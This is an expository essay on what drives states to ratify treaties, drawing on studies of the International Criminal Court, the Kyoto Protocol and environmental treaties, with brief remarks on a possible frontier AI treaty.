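Suppose a state does 50 per cent of its trade with country A, 30 per cent with B and 20 per cent with C. If B and C have ratified and A has not, the score is (0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.5. The score would be the same if only A had ratified.

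States value more than trade in their partners. *Dependence Networks and the International Criminal Court*, by Goodliffe, Hawkins and colleagues, also considers security alliances and shared memberships in international organisations. A state's most important partner can differ across these networks. Suppose that A is the state's only ally, but the state shares 20 memberships with A, 45 with B and 35 with C.

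| Network | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Score if B and C have ratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Alliances | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared organisations | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

A government that relies on A for its defence would probably care most about the alliance, but the arithmetic cannot show how much more weight to give it. For a frontier AI treaty, the supply of advanced chips and cloud computing might matter more than any of these three.

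A score built from trade shares also leaves out how much trade matters to the state. Two countries with the same partners in the same proportions get the same score, even if one trades five times as much relative to the size of its economy. A partner that has not ratified also counts as zero, whether it opposes the treaty or is slow to ratify. In 2004 both the United States and Japan would have counted as zero for the International Criminal Court, although the United States was campaigning against the Court and Japan joined it three years later. Scoring active opponents as −1 instead would lower the state's trade score from 0.5 to 0 if A opposed the treaty.

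### Dependence networks and the International Criminal Court

Goodliffe and colleagues followed states' decisions about the Rome Statute month by month from 1998 to 2004. They found that dependence networks strongly affected whether and when a state signed and ratified. Some of the drawbacks of ratifying also affected these decisions, but they found little support for many conventional explanations.

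The EU was meanwhile asking governments directly to support the Court. A government that receives such a request knows what the EU wants, though it may still have to guess what would follow a refusal. Some states whose ratification dates suggest that they were anticipating a partner's reaction may therefore have been responding to diplomacy, or to offers that outsiders never heard about. Even a state that ratified soon after a request may not have been persuaded by it, because the EU may have concentrated on governments that were already close to ratifying.

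### Australia's divided partners

Australia's most important partners disagreed about the International Criminal Court. All 15 EU members and New Zealand had ratified the Rome Statute by mid-May 2002. The United States, Australia's main military ally, opposed the Court, and Australian troops were serving alongside Americans in Afghanistan. Australia ratified on 1 July 2002, with a declaration that stressed the priority of its own courts.

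Australia's decision to ratify is consistent with the idea that European partners mattered, since an alliance score alone would have predicted that it would stay out. But its trade ties don't clearly predict ratification either, because Japan and China were among its largest trading partners and neither had joined. Australia had also belonged to the like-minded group in Rome, so it favoured the Court before any of its partners had ratified.

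Another possible explanation for the timing is that Australia wanted a vote at the first meeting of the Court's members, whatever the Europeans did. By ratifying on 1 July, it became a member on 1 September, two days before that meeting.

Australia could also expect a mild reaction from the United States, which needed Australian help in Afghanistan and soon exempted Australia from the cuts in aid to the Court's members. A state that relies on a partner will therefore fear its reaction only if it expects the partner to care enough to damage a relationship that benefits both.

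### International links and domestic conditions

Environmental treaties are numerous enough to allow a broader comparison. *A Comparison of International and Domestic Sources of Global Governance Dynamics* (Koubi, Bernauer and colleagues, 2010) studies how 180 countries responded to 255 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. By 2000, France had ratified 132 of them and Bhutan only eight. The paper examines whether a country's links with others explain such differences better than its income, level of democracy and other domestic conditions.

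All but one of the international links predicted ratification better. A country was more likely to ratify if it belonged to more international organisations, or if more countries, or a larger share of its own region, had already ratified. A rise of 20 percentage points in the region's share increased the odds of ratifying in a given year by roughly 65 to 100 per cent, allowing for rounding in the published figures. Moving from the most autocratic to the most democratic end of the scale increased the odds by only about 10 to 35 per cent. Ratifications make up less than 1 per cent of the yearly observations, so odds and rates are nearly the same here. Democracy mattered much more in Milewicz and Snidal's smaller and more varied set of treaties.

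The exception was integration into the world economy. Countries that traded more relative to the size of their economies were slightly less likely to ratify. Koubi and colleagues had expected this, because many environmental treaties act like a tax on exports. The result concerns how much a country trades, not whether its partners have ratified, so it does not contradict the argument about dependence. A very open economy could ratify slowly on average but move faster once its main customers had joined.

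### Whose ratifications others follow

A regional average gives every neighbour the same weight. In *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics*, Campbell, Marrs and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate which countries influenced which others. Skyler Cranmer, whose findings on free-riding were discussed earlier, was part of the team. Their data cover environmental treaties from 1972 to 2000 and build on Koubi and colleagues' data, so the two studies are not independent.

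The method does not start from trade or alliances. It infers influence from the order in which states act. Marrs, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring Influence Networks from Longitudinal Bipartite Relational Data*, explain the model behind it. In simplified form, the influence of other states on state *i*'s decision about a treaty is

*a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + *a*₃*x*₃ + …

Here *x* is 1 if another state ratified the same treaty in the previous three years and 0 otherwise. *a* measures how strongly state *i* tends to follow that other state. It is positive if *i* usually ratifies afterwards and negative if *i* tends to stay out. A second set of terms allows a state's ratification of one treaty to affect its chance of ratifying another.

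In these estimates, the United States has a strong positive influence on Mexico, as does Britain on France and Iceland on Norway. Most possible pairs show no clear influence, and a typical state follows only a few others. Positive influence is more common between countries with economies of similar size. This does not fit the dependence explanation well, since dependence should make influence run mainly from large economies to small ones. It fits better with countries learning from comparable countries, or with similar countries making similar choices independently.

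The earlier finding that countries were less likely to ratify once others on their continent had done so is also less clear-cut. Campbell and colleagues found that negative influence, where it exists, occurs more often between states on the same continent. In the same model, the estimate for the number of regional ratifications remained positive, though not statistically significant. A few neighbours may therefore discourage one another from ratifying without the region as a whole having that effect.

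To illustrate indirect influence, Campbell and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the United States had not ratified the UN climate convention in 1992. Russia's estimated chance of ratifying by 2000 was about 40 per cent without American ratification and 85 per cent with it. American ratification also raised the estimated chances for Nigeria, Thailand and Uruguay, although none of them had a significant direct tie to the United States. In the model, the United States influenced 35 states directly and another 143, more weakly, through one intermediary.

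The Russian figure comes from a calculation, not from an observed change in Russian policy. Russia's economy and emissions had also collapsed after 1990, so the convention required little of it, and it might have joined anyway.

The model also treats the influence between each pair of states as constant over the whole period, although patterns of influence probably changed when the Soviet Union fell. Yamagata and colleagues studied 166 countries and eight environmental treaties from 1981 to 2008. Until 1990, both strong and weak countries tended to ratify after one of the superpowers had done so. Afterwards, only weaker countries still followed the United States or Russia. They also followed their neighbours, their diplomatic partners and countries with similar economies, religions or languages. More powerful countries acted more independently and tended to ratify different treaties from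 their economic peers.

This result supports the distinction between power and dependence better than the American influence on Russia does. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that less powerful states have more reason to worry about their reputation and need other countries' goodwill more. But weaker states may also copy others because they have fewer experts to study a treaty themselves, so the same pattern could come from learning.

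### When similarity looks like influence

Partners often resemble each other and face the same events, so they may ratify the same treaties without any influence between them. This makes it hard for researchers to show that states influence one another. Francis Galton raised a similar problem in 1889, when he pointed out that societies can share a custom by inheriting it from common ancestors or borrowing it from one another, as well as by developing it independently.

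Suppose that ten democracies do 80 per cent of their trade with one another and 20 per cent with ten autocracies, while the autocracies do 80 per cent of their trade with one another and 20 per cent with the democracies. Partners' decisions have no influence on whether a state ratifies. Each year, a democracy that has not ratified the treaty has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, and an autocracy has a 2 per cent chance. After five years, about 67 per cent of the democracies and 10 per cent of the autocracies have ratified. Weighted by trade, the share of partners that have ratified is about 56 per cent for a democracy and 21 per cent for an autocracy. The remaining democracies, which have the higher share, will still be ten times as likely as the remaining autocracies to ratify in a given year, even though that share has no effect on them.

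Comparing democracies only with other democracies would remove this false result, but researchers can do this only for similarities that someone has measured. The problem may arise with the Rome Statute. *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court* reports that democracies with little internal violence, which would find it easiest to comply, were the most likely to ratify. Many of these states are in Europe and trade mainly with one another. Goodliffe and colleagues control for some costs of ratification and for other conventional explanations, which reduces the problem, but they could not have accounted for every shared attitude towards international law.

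Monthly data show the order of ratifications more precisely than yearly data, but states may still ratify close together because of a shared event rather than because one followed another. On 11 April 2002, ten states, including Romania, Jordan, Mongolia and Cambodia, deposited their ratifications of the Rome Statute together at a ceremony in New York, taking the treaty past the 60 it needed to enter into force. The ceremony explains why they chose the same day, and the treaty's approaching entry into force gave many other governments a reason to hurry.

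Koubi and colleagues also have to separate the influence of other states from the appeal of the treaty itself. An attractive treaty will have many members and keep gaining new ones, so the number of earlier ratifications could predict later ones even if no government cared about it. The researchers controlled for a treaty's age and for broad regional differences, and also ran a version that compared countries only within the same treaty. The main results held, except that ratification by countries at the same income level, which had made no clear difference before, now appeared to make a state less likely to join. The within-treaty comparison removes the effect of a treaty's lasting popularity, but not the effect of a scandal or scientific discovery that suddenly makes it more attractive to everyone.

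Another problem with inferring influence from the order of ratification is that one state may ratify after another only because its domestic approval process takes longer. Suppose two governments independently decide, on the same day, to join every treaty they are offered, but one needs a year to get approval at home and the other needs two. The slower state will always ratify a year after the faster one, and a model based on the order of ratification will wrongly classify it as a follower. Campbell and colleagues control for legislative approval, but not for how long it usually takes.

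Some of the estimated ties may also be accidental. With 186 states there are more than 34,000 possible ties between pairs, so a few will look strong by chance, although the method sets many weak ones to zero. One of the strongest negative ties runs from Kuwait to Tajikistan, which became independent only in 1991 and so has less than ten years of data. Campbell and colleagues' model fit the ratifications used to build it far better than a conventional model did, but they claim only that it predicted other ratifications at least as well.

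Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations consistent with influence, and that data like theirs don't allow a direct causal test. Cranmer was less cautious when he told the Mershon Center that the team now had a good way to measure influence between countries.

Researchers could still narrow down the possible explanations by comparing many pairs of similar states, where one sells 40 per cent of its exports to a country that ratifies unexpectedly and the other sells only 5 per cent. If dependence matters, the more exposed state should tend to ratify sooner. Researchers could also check whether a partner's ratification next year predicts a state's decision this year just as accurately as the partner's ratification last year does. If so, a common cause would be more likely than the partner's influence.

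The order of ratification could be misleading if a government acts before its partner does. Mexico ratified the Montreal Protocol shortly before the United States, but after the US Senate had approved it. Mexico's government may have acted partly because it expected the United States to join. A model based only on the order of ratification would leave out that influence, and might even classify Mexico as the leader.

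## Domestic politics and the capacity to ratify

Costs, threats and partners affect whether a government wants to ratify a treaty. Its ability to do so depends on other domestic political actors and on having officials who can do the legal work.

### Veto players and approval thresholds

A veto player is a domestic actor whose consent is needed for ratification, such as a president, a chamber of parliament, a coalition partner or a constitutional court. Constitutions differ in how many veto players they create and how much agreement they require. In Israel and Bangladesh, the government can ratify by itself. Many countries require a majority in one or both chambers, and some require a supermajority, such as the two-thirds Senate vote in the United States.

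Raising the ratification threshold gives the deciding vote to a more reluctant legislator. In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, the most willing would accept a treaty burden of up to 100, the next 99, and so on down to 1. If ratification needs 51 votes, the treaty can impose a burden of up to 50. If it needs 67, the limit falls to 34. The number of veto players matters less than how reluctant the most reluctant one is. Adding a second chamber with the same threshold and range of opinion would change nothing, but adding a coalition partner that accepts no more than 10 would lower the limit to 10.

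In *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, Spilker and Koubi (2016) tested whether domestic approval requirements slow ratification, using the decisions of about 160 countries on 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. Requiring legislative approval made no clear difference by itself. But where approval required a supermajority, the odds of ratifying in a given year were about a third lower than where the government could decide alone. This effect was not due solely to the United States.

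Spilker and Koubi also classed a treaty as "hard" if it had at least two of three features: quantified targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. Hard treaties had almost 24 per cent lower odds of ratification. A state's predicted chance of ratifying a soft treaty by simple majority was more than twice its chance of ratifying a hard one by supermajority. A frontier AI treaty with numerical limits and inspections would count as hard.

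The result for ordinary approval is less surprising given that many governments control a parliamentary majority and can avoid signing treaties that parliament would reject. The measure is also rough, because it applies constitutions as they stood in 2007 to decisions going back to 1950. But leaving out countries in transition, whose constitutions were the most likely to have changed, did not alter the main results.

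Some states had to amend their constitutions before joining the International Criminal Court, because the Rome Statute overrides the immunity that many constitutions give to presidents and members of parliament. Amending a constitution is usually harder than passing a law, and Simmons and Danner (2009), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, found that this requirement made a state 49 to 61 per cent less likely to ratify. It also explains some of the delays among the Court's supporters. Chile's constitutional court ruled in 2002 that the statute conflicted with the constitution, and the constitution was not amended until 2009. Mexico also had to amend its constitution first.

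### Governments, elections and interest groups

In a parliamentary system the legislature chooses the government, so the two rarely disagree about a treaty, whereas a president can face a legislature run by opponents. McLean and Stone, in *The Kyoto Protocol*, found that among the 36 countries that accepted emission targets under the protocol, those with parliamentary systems ratified about eight times as fast as the others. Countries ratified later if an opposition party held a majority in the lower house or if the government was right-wing. On a scale from −3 for the far left to 3 for the far right, each point to the right cut the ratification rate by nearly three-quarters. With so few countries, the exact sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

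An approaching election made no clear difference in the same data, but an election can change the outcome by replacing the government. Australia signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, but its conservative government then refused to ratify it. After Labor won the November 2007 election, the new prime minister, Kevin Rudd, signed the instrument of ratification on his first day in office.

Interest groups try to influence both governments and legislators. A group that wants ratification has to win over every veto player, while a group that opposes it needs only one. This may be why Fredriksson and Ujhelyi (cited in Spilker and Koubi) found that environmental lobbying raised the chance of ratification less in countries with more veto players. Some industries are so important to a state that they hardly need to lobby. No member of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, had ratified the Kyoto Protocol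 by the end of 2003. Most joined within a few months of Russia's ratification in November 2004, once their absence could no longer stop the protocol from taking effect.

### Civil society and economic position

Roberts, Parks and Vásquez (2004), in *Who Ratifies Environmental Treaties and Why?*, counted how many of 22 major environmental treaties each of 192 countries had ratified by April 1999. The best single predictor was the number of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in the country. Countries whose citizens were better able to choose their government and hold it to account also tended to ratify more treaties.

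Roberts and colleagues trace these differences to the economy. Colonial powers organised many economies around the export of a few raw materials. Countries that still depend on such exports tend to have an elite that lives off them, relies on the state and opposes environmental rules. These countries also leave less room for independent groups. A collapse in the price of one commodity can also leave the government without money.

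Roberts and colleagues measured how a narrow range of exports affects ratification by multiplying the effects along each route. A country whose exports were one standard deviation narrower had 0.633 standard deviations fewer NGOs, and one standard deviation more NGOs was associated with 0.98 standard deviations more ratifications. The effect through NGOs is therefore 0.62 standard deviations fewer ratifications (−0.633 × 0.98 = −0.62).

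| Route from narrow exports to ratification | Effect |
|---|---|
| Fewer NGOs | −0.62 |
| Less accountable government, which leads to fewer NGOs | −0.16 |
| Less accountable government | −0.08 |
| A more damaged environment | −0.02 |
| Direct effect | +0.30 |
| **Total** | **about −0.6** |

The direct effect was unexpectedly positive. Among countries with equally accountable governments and the same number of NGOs, those with narrow exports had ratified somewhat more treaties.

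The NGO result is weaker evidence of environmental pressure than it appears. The count includes groups that have nothing to do with the environment, and it dates from 2000, after the ratifications it is supposed to explain. The model also leaves out income, so the NGO count may partly reflect a country's wealth.

### Unwilling or unable

A state can stay outside a treaty because its government does not want to join or because it lacks the capacity to ratify. Before ratifying, officials have to compare the text with existing law, estimate what it will cost, draft any new legislation and find time for it in parliament. Suppose a ministry's lawyers can prepare four treaties a year but receive six. After five years, ten treaties will be waiting, and a new one will wait two and a half years even if nobody opposes it.

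Direct evidence on the capacity to ratify is scarce. Roberts and colleagues suggest that some poor countries lack the money and staff even to attend the meetings where governments draft treaties. They also tested an index of government effectiveness, which covers the quality of the bureaucracy and competence of civil servants. The index correlated with ratification at 0.62, but had no significant effect once the model included exports and NGOs. Countries with effective governments also tend to have many NGOs, so the data can barely separate the effects of the two.

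Comparing how quickly a state ratifies different treaties would help show whether its government is overloaded or unwilling. An overloaded government should be slow with every treaty, including those it would gain from, and should speed up if someone lends it lawyers or a model law. An unwilling government should be slow only with the treaties it dislikes, and legal help should make no difference. Treaties that offer assistance attract many more ratifications, but this does not settle the matter, because the money could be paying reluctant states to ratify or giving willing ones the capacity to do so.

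Capacity also depends partly on priorities. Palau has one of the world's smallest governments but was the first to ratify the High Seas Treaty. A government that assigns its only treaty lawyer to other work is giving ratification a lower priority, though it may cite a lack of staff to avoid causing offense.

A lack of expertise can even speed up ratification, because a government that cannot estimate a treaty's cost may not notice a reason to hesitate. An official at the World Bank's Warsaw office told McLean and Stone that "Poland signed many treaties without much investigation into their costs". Such a state will look committed in ratification statistics but may have trouble complying later.

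Domestic causes of delay are easier to see in investment treaties between two countries, which protect each country's investors in the other, because neither country can free-ride or wait for sixty others to join. According to Haftel and Thompson's *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification*, about 600 of these treaties had been signed but not ratified in the early 2010s, including some involving Brazil or Russia. Their *Delayed ratification* (2013) examines why some treaties take much longer to ratify than others, using data on 2,595 treaties from 1959 to 2007.

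How long a government takes to ratify a treaty it has signed may depend on both how tightly domestic institutions constrain the executive and how well the government can foresee obstacles to ratification. A government that knows its legislature will reject a treaty has little reason to sign it, so even a very strict legislature need not produce a backlog. Delays should build up where the legislature is powerful and its reaction is hard to predict. After the Cold War, governments signed investment treaties at a faster rate but took longer on average to ratify them. New democracies had given their legislatures real power in those years, which fits this explanation, but governments may also have signed more treaties than their officials could process.

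### Why autocracies join

Milewicz and Snidal found that democracies generally ratify more treaties than autocracies. Roberts and colleagues think this is because voters can punish a government that breaks its promises, which makes the promises more believable. The political scientist Eric Neumayer gives a different reason for environmental treaties: a free press and freedom of association let citizens campaign for them. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot properly test one explanation against the other with their data.

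Neither explanation accounts for the autocracies that join treaties that could send their own leaders to prison. Hashimoto's *Autocratic Consent to International Law* (2019) counts 123 states that accepted the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction between 1998 and 2017. About 44 per cent of the members were autocracies at some point in that period.

Simmons and Danner argue that some of these governments joined the Court to make a promise believable. A government that wants to end a civil war needs its opponents to trust that it won't massacre them once they stop fighting. Rebels will not believe this promise if they know the government would later gain by breaking it. If membership of the Court adds an expected punishment larger than that gain, the government no longer benefits from breaking the promise, and the rebels have a reason to negotiate. A democracy can make the same promise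 believable through its own courts, press and elections, so it has less to gain from joining an international court. It also has more reason to avoid joining if it has recently fought a civil war.

To test this, Simmons and Danner grouped states by type of government and by whether they had fought a civil war since 1990 with at least 25 battle deaths in a single year. They then followed each state's decision on the Rome Statute quarter by quarter. The table gives the hazard ratios relative to peaceful autocracies.

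| | No recent civil war | Recent civil war |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracy** | 2.6 | 0.37 |
| **Autocracy** | 1 | 2.84 |

Among states with a recent civil war, autocracies ratified almost eight times as fast as democracies. Simmons and Danner found a similar pattern when they used the strength of the rule of law instead of democracy. Peaceful democracies, which had little to fear from the Court, also joined quickly.

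The figures do not show what the autocrats intended, and the governments have revealed very little. Most ratified with hardly any public debate, and their statements consist of general remarks about justice and peace.

Hashimoto proposes that autocrats join the Court to use it against their rivals. They control much of the evidence about their own crimes, so they can obstruct a case against themselves. An indictment may also make potential supporters less willing to back a violent challenger, because rich democracies may cut off money to the country if the challenger takes power. The governments of Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo referred conflicts with their internal enemies to the Court.

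Simmons and Danner give two reasons to doubt that governments use the Court against rebels. A government cannot refer only its enemies' crimes, because a referral covers the whole conflict. Governments with an ongoing civil war were also no quicker to join, although they would have had the most use for it. But a seemingly serious legal risk may not worry a ruler who can withhold documents and intimidate witnesses. By early 2019 the Court had indicted only four leaders in office.

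In Hashimoto's statistical analysis, autocracies were more likely to join the Court the more they relied on capital from democratic governments, while such reliance had no effect on democracies. Autocrats may also have joined to please these donors, many of which supported the Court. That would be an ordinary effect of dependence, but it does not explain why reliance on the same donors had no effect on democracies.

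The UN Convention against Torture raises a similar puzzle. In *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, Vreeland (2008) observes that dictatorships that practise torture are more likely to join it than those that don't, and attributes this to political parties. Vreeland argues that where a dictator allows no parties, or only one, few people openly oppose the regime, so it tortures less and faces little pressure to make gestures against torture. Where several parties exist, the regime tortures more because it faces more dissent, and organised groups can press it to join the convention.

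A rival explanation is that rulers join to frighten their opponents. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, model the decision as a signal. A ruler who signs and then keeps torturing is more likely to be prosecuted if he loses power. Only a ruler determined to do whatever it takes to keep power would accept that risk, so his opponents conclude that resistance is hopeless. If this is right, joining the torture convention sends people at home the opposite signal from the one Simmons and Danner think joining the Court sends.

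Foreign rewards seem to explain less here. According to the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2010), Simmons and others argue that Western states would have little reason to reward such insincere promises, and that there is no evidence they do.

### Two-level games

Domestic opposition might also help a government in negotiations. In 1988 Robert Putnam described treaty-making as a two-level game, in which a government must satisfy both foreign partners and domestic veto players. A negotiator who can truthfully say that parliament will reject the current draft may win better terms.

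The need for parliamentary approval can improve a government's terms in a treaty negotiation or prevent a treaty altogether. Suppose a government is negotiating how much to cut its emissions. Its partners insist on at least 2 per cent, the government would accept up to 8, and the two sides settle halfway, at 5. If everyone knows that parliament will reject anything above 4, the halfway point falls to 3. But if parliament will accept no more than 1, no agreement is possible.

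Putnam's best-known example is the 1978 summit in Bonn. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, personally favoured a modest increase in public spending but cited opposition to it at home. In return for his agreement, the United States made concessions on energy and Britain on trade.

If the argument is right, a treaty that sets different terms for different states should give easier terms to states with greater obstacles at home, and easier terms should make a state more likely to ratify.

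One weakness of the argument is that it treats legislators as if they cared only about costs at home. Legislators who want other countries to cut their emissions may accept a demanding target because they know foreign parliaments will otherwise refuse demanding targets of their own. They may also let an international body negotiate for them, as McLean and Stone think happened in Europe.

### The Kyoto test

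The Kyoto Protocol is a good test of these predictions because it gave each industrialised country a numerical emission quota. The 2001 Marrakesh conference then loosened many quotas by giving credit for forests and farmland. McLean and Stone measured how generous each quota was by subtracting from it the country's expected 2010 emissions without the treaty.

McLean and Stone found no sign that generous quotas sped up ratification, using either the original or the revised figures. Taken alone, this is fairly weak evidence against the two-level argument, because reluctant and willing states would have ratified at about the same pace if negotiators had given each reluctant state just enough to win it over. McLean and Stone therefore also used what governments knew in 1997 to estimate how long each state would probably take to ratify. They found that states that seemed likely to be slow had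 not received easier quotas.

In the United States, for example, the Senate resolved before the Kyoto conference that it would oppose any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. European negotiators regarded this as a bargaining tactic. McLean and Stone estimate that the quota in the resulting Kyoto Protocol required the United States to emit about 1.3 billion tonnes less carbon dioxide than it otherwise would have, by far the largest reduction of any country. President Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate.

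A state's relationship with the European Union predicted the timing of ratification much better. Among all countries, EU members and candidates ratified 2.5 to 3 times as fast as others. Among countries with targets, the hazard ratio was 36 for members and about 22 for candidates.

Those last two figures are imprecise. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to about 400 for members, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is not. Of the 36 countries with targets, 27 were EU members or candidates, leaving only nine from which to judge how governments behave without that connection. The 15 members also decided collectively and deposited their ratifications together on 31 May 2002, so their ratifications are not independent pieces of evidence.

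The Kyoto results therefore count against the claim that domestic obstacles help governments negotiate better terms, at least for this treaty. Domestic politics still mattered, since parliamentary systems, opposition majorities and right-wing governments all affected how fast countries with emissions targets ratified.

### Poland and the new EU members

Poland applied to join the EU in 1994. Candidates had to adopt the EU's environmental laws and ratify every international environmental agreement the EU had joined. They could negotiate only over when each law would take effect. Poland asked for extra time in nine areas and received it in seven. Its parliament was often divided, but it passed the required measures because rejecting them would have put membership at risk. The environment minister, Stanisław Żelichowski, spoke of the political benefits for European integration, and Poland ratified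 the Kyoto Protocol in December 2002.

Kyoto also required little of Poland. The protocol let former communist countries measure their cuts against a base year from before their industries collapsed. Poland's target was 6 per cent below its base-year level, which allowed it to emit 15.5 per cent more than in 1990, and the Marrakesh changes raised that margin to 17.4 per cent. Parliament might well have ratified such a treaty without pressure from the EU.

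McLean and Stone argue that the EU later took this advantage away. In 2005 the European Commission made Poland give its companies 16.5 per cent fewer emission permits than it had planned, despite their protests. But those permits belonged to the EU's own trading scheme, and Poland later sold part of its Kyoto surplus to other governments, so it did not lose the whole advantage.

In the wider set of treaties Elsig and colleagues studied, new democracies that joined the EU were also much more likely to ratify than other new democracies. Recent democratisation is therefore not enough to explain why they ratified so readily. The EU may have chosen candidates that already favoured international cooperation, but the requirement to ratify suggests that membership had its own effect.

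The EU's influence over a country is strongest before the country joins, because the EU can still refuse to admit it. McLean and Stone expected new members to resist further environmental concessions once their membership was secure. In 2011 and 2012 Poland blocked agreement among EU governments on longer-term climate goals.

### Russia

Russia seems at first to be the best example of a two-level game. Its emissions had fallen 28 per cent during the 1990s, yet its Kyoto target allowed it to return to the 1990 level. After the American withdrawal, the protocol needed Russia's ratification, so Russia was able to almost double its forest credit at Marrakesh. It then delayed ratification for three more years. The president of the Russian Academy of Sciences wrote to Vladimir Putin that the protocol lacked a scientific basis, and Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, compared it to fascism.

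None of these opponents could have stopped Putin. His party controlled the Duma, the lower house of parliament. Once he decided in favour, the Duma approved the protocol by 334 votes to 73 on 22 October 2004, the upper house followed within five days, and he signed the law on 5 November. Russia's leverage came from being a pivotal state, and the public debate at most helped Putin appear undecided.

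Putin wanted a concession on trade from the EU in exchange for ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. Russia was trying to join the World Trade Organization, and the EU could block its entry. The EU had been demanding that Russia first raise its domestic gas prices to world levels, because cheap gas subsidised Russian industry. It dropped this demand to secure ratification. Higher gas prices would probably have reduced Russian emissions far more than the protocol did.

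The EU thus helped secure both ratifications, but it had to offer Russia a separate deal, while Poland accepted the standard terms of EU membership. The EU could remove only its own objections to Russia joining the World Trade Organization. Russia still had to satisfy the other members and did not join until 2012.

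## Reservations, partial compliance and withdrawal

Statistical studies of ratification record a state as either inside or outside a treaty. But a government can join and exempt itself from part of the text, do nothing after joining, or later leave. Two members of the same treaty may therefore have made very different commitments.

### Ways to limit a commitment

A reservation is a statement a state makes when signing or joining a treaty to exclude or change the legal effect of some of the treaty's terms for itself. When Saudi Arabia joined the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2000, it stated that it had no obligation to observe any term that conflicted with Islamic law. The Vienna Convention forbids reservations incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, and several European governments objected on this ground. But they did not want to shut Saudi Arabia out of the treaty,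 so it remained a member and kept its reservation.

Negotiators can prevent this by banning reservations, as they did in the Rome Statute and the Mine Ban Convention, or by allowing only particular ones. Canada's statement on marine genetic resources used an exception that the High Seas Treaty expressly permits.

An interpretive declaration sets out how a government understands a treaty, without claiming to change its legal effect. When Australia ratified the Rome Statute in 2002, it declared that it would surrender nobody to the International Criminal Court until it had had a full opportunity to investigate or prosecute the case itself, and that any surrender would need a certificate from its attorney-general. It also declared that it understood the Court would interpret the crimes in line with Australian law. The Court's judges decide what the statute means, so the declaration probably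 did more to reassure politicians at home than to limit the Court. A statement labelled a declaration may still legally be a reservation. Uruguay declared that it would apply the statute in accordance with its constitution, and several European governments objected that this was in fact a reservation.

Reservations are not a reliable sign of bad faith. Eric Neumayer found that liberal democracies attach more reservations and declarations to human rights treaties than other states do. A government that plans to ignore a treaty can accept it without reservations, but one whose courts will enforce it has to read the terms closely.

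Some states ratify a treaty without passing the laws they need to carry it out. Hungary ratified the Rome Statute in 2001 but did not make it part of Hungarian law. In 2023 a senior minister, Gergely Gulyás, said Hungary therefore could not arrest Vladimir Putin, whom the International Criminal Court wanted for alleged war crimes. In 2025 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, also wanted by the Court, visited Budapest and was not arrested. The Court's judges ruled that no country can use its domestic law to escape its obligations, according to ABC Color's *La CPI celebra que Hungría frene su salida del tribunal* (2026).

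Withdrawal ends a state's future obligations, but usually not those it incurred as a member. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in March 2019, a year after giving notice. In March 2025 the Philippine police arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to The Hague over killings that took place while the country was still a member.

Most treaties have a clause on how to leave. For those that don't, the Vienna Convention supplies default rules (Helfer, *Terminating Treaties*). A state may then withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, but the UN replied that it could do so only if every other party agreed.

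### Ratifying without meaning to comply

The political scientist Beth Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that membership lists misclassify two kinds of government. "False positives" ratify without meaning to comply. "False negatives" support a treaty's principles but do not ratify, often because of domestic obstacles such as a supermajority rule. The United States, for example, has followed most of the Law of the Sea Convention since 1983 without joining it.

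Simmons argues that insincere ratifiers often join because their neighbours have and they hope to avoid criticism. Pressure from a great power could also lead states to ratify insincerely, because outsiders can see whether a state has ratified much more easily than whether it complies. Suppose that ratifying a treaty costs a state 1 in legal work, that complying costs another 4, and that a partner offers 3 for ratification. The state gains 2 if it only ratifies, loses 2 if it also complies, and gets 0 if it stays out. It therefore ratifies without complying.

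A larger reward doesn't solve this problem unless it depends on compliance. Suppose the partner offers 6 but withholds it if it catches the state cheating, which happens with probability *q*. Complying brings 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, and cheating brings an average of 6(1 − *q*) − 1. The state complies when

1 ≥ 5 − 6*q*, which means *q* ≥ 2/3.

Studies of compliance have reached mixed conclusions. Oona Hathaway (2002) compared 166 countries and found that those that had ratified human rights treaties did not generally behave better than similar non-members, and sometimes behaved worse. Christopher Fariss (2014) attributed part of this result to how human rights records are scored. Monitors have become stricter over time, so the same conduct now earns a worse score than it did when few states had ratified. After adjusting for this, he found that members of the torture convention respected human rights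 somewhat more than non-members.

Simmons also found improvements after ratification, mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Citizens there had a reason to invoke the treaties and some chance of success. Domestic courts and activists could therefore later hold a government to a treaty it had ratified insincerely.

None of these results separates states that ratified under pressure from those that ratified willingly. Candidates for EU membership provide a better test, because the EU required them to adopt its laws. Ulrich Sedelmeier (2008) found that in their first four years the new eastern members broke EU law less often than most older members, judging by the cases the European Commission brought against them. Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib (2008) found that the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia had mostly passed the EU employment laws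 they studied, but that courts and labour inspectors often failed to enforce them.

Both findings fit the idea that pressure works best on what outsiders can observe. But the EU can take its members to court for as long as they belong, and very few treaties allow this, so states that ratify other treaties under pressure may comply less well. Pressure that continues after ratification can apparently change behaviour as well as formal commitments. Emilie Hafner-Burton (2005) found that trade agreements reduced repression when they tied benefits to a government's human rights record, while human rights agreements without such benefits generally did not.

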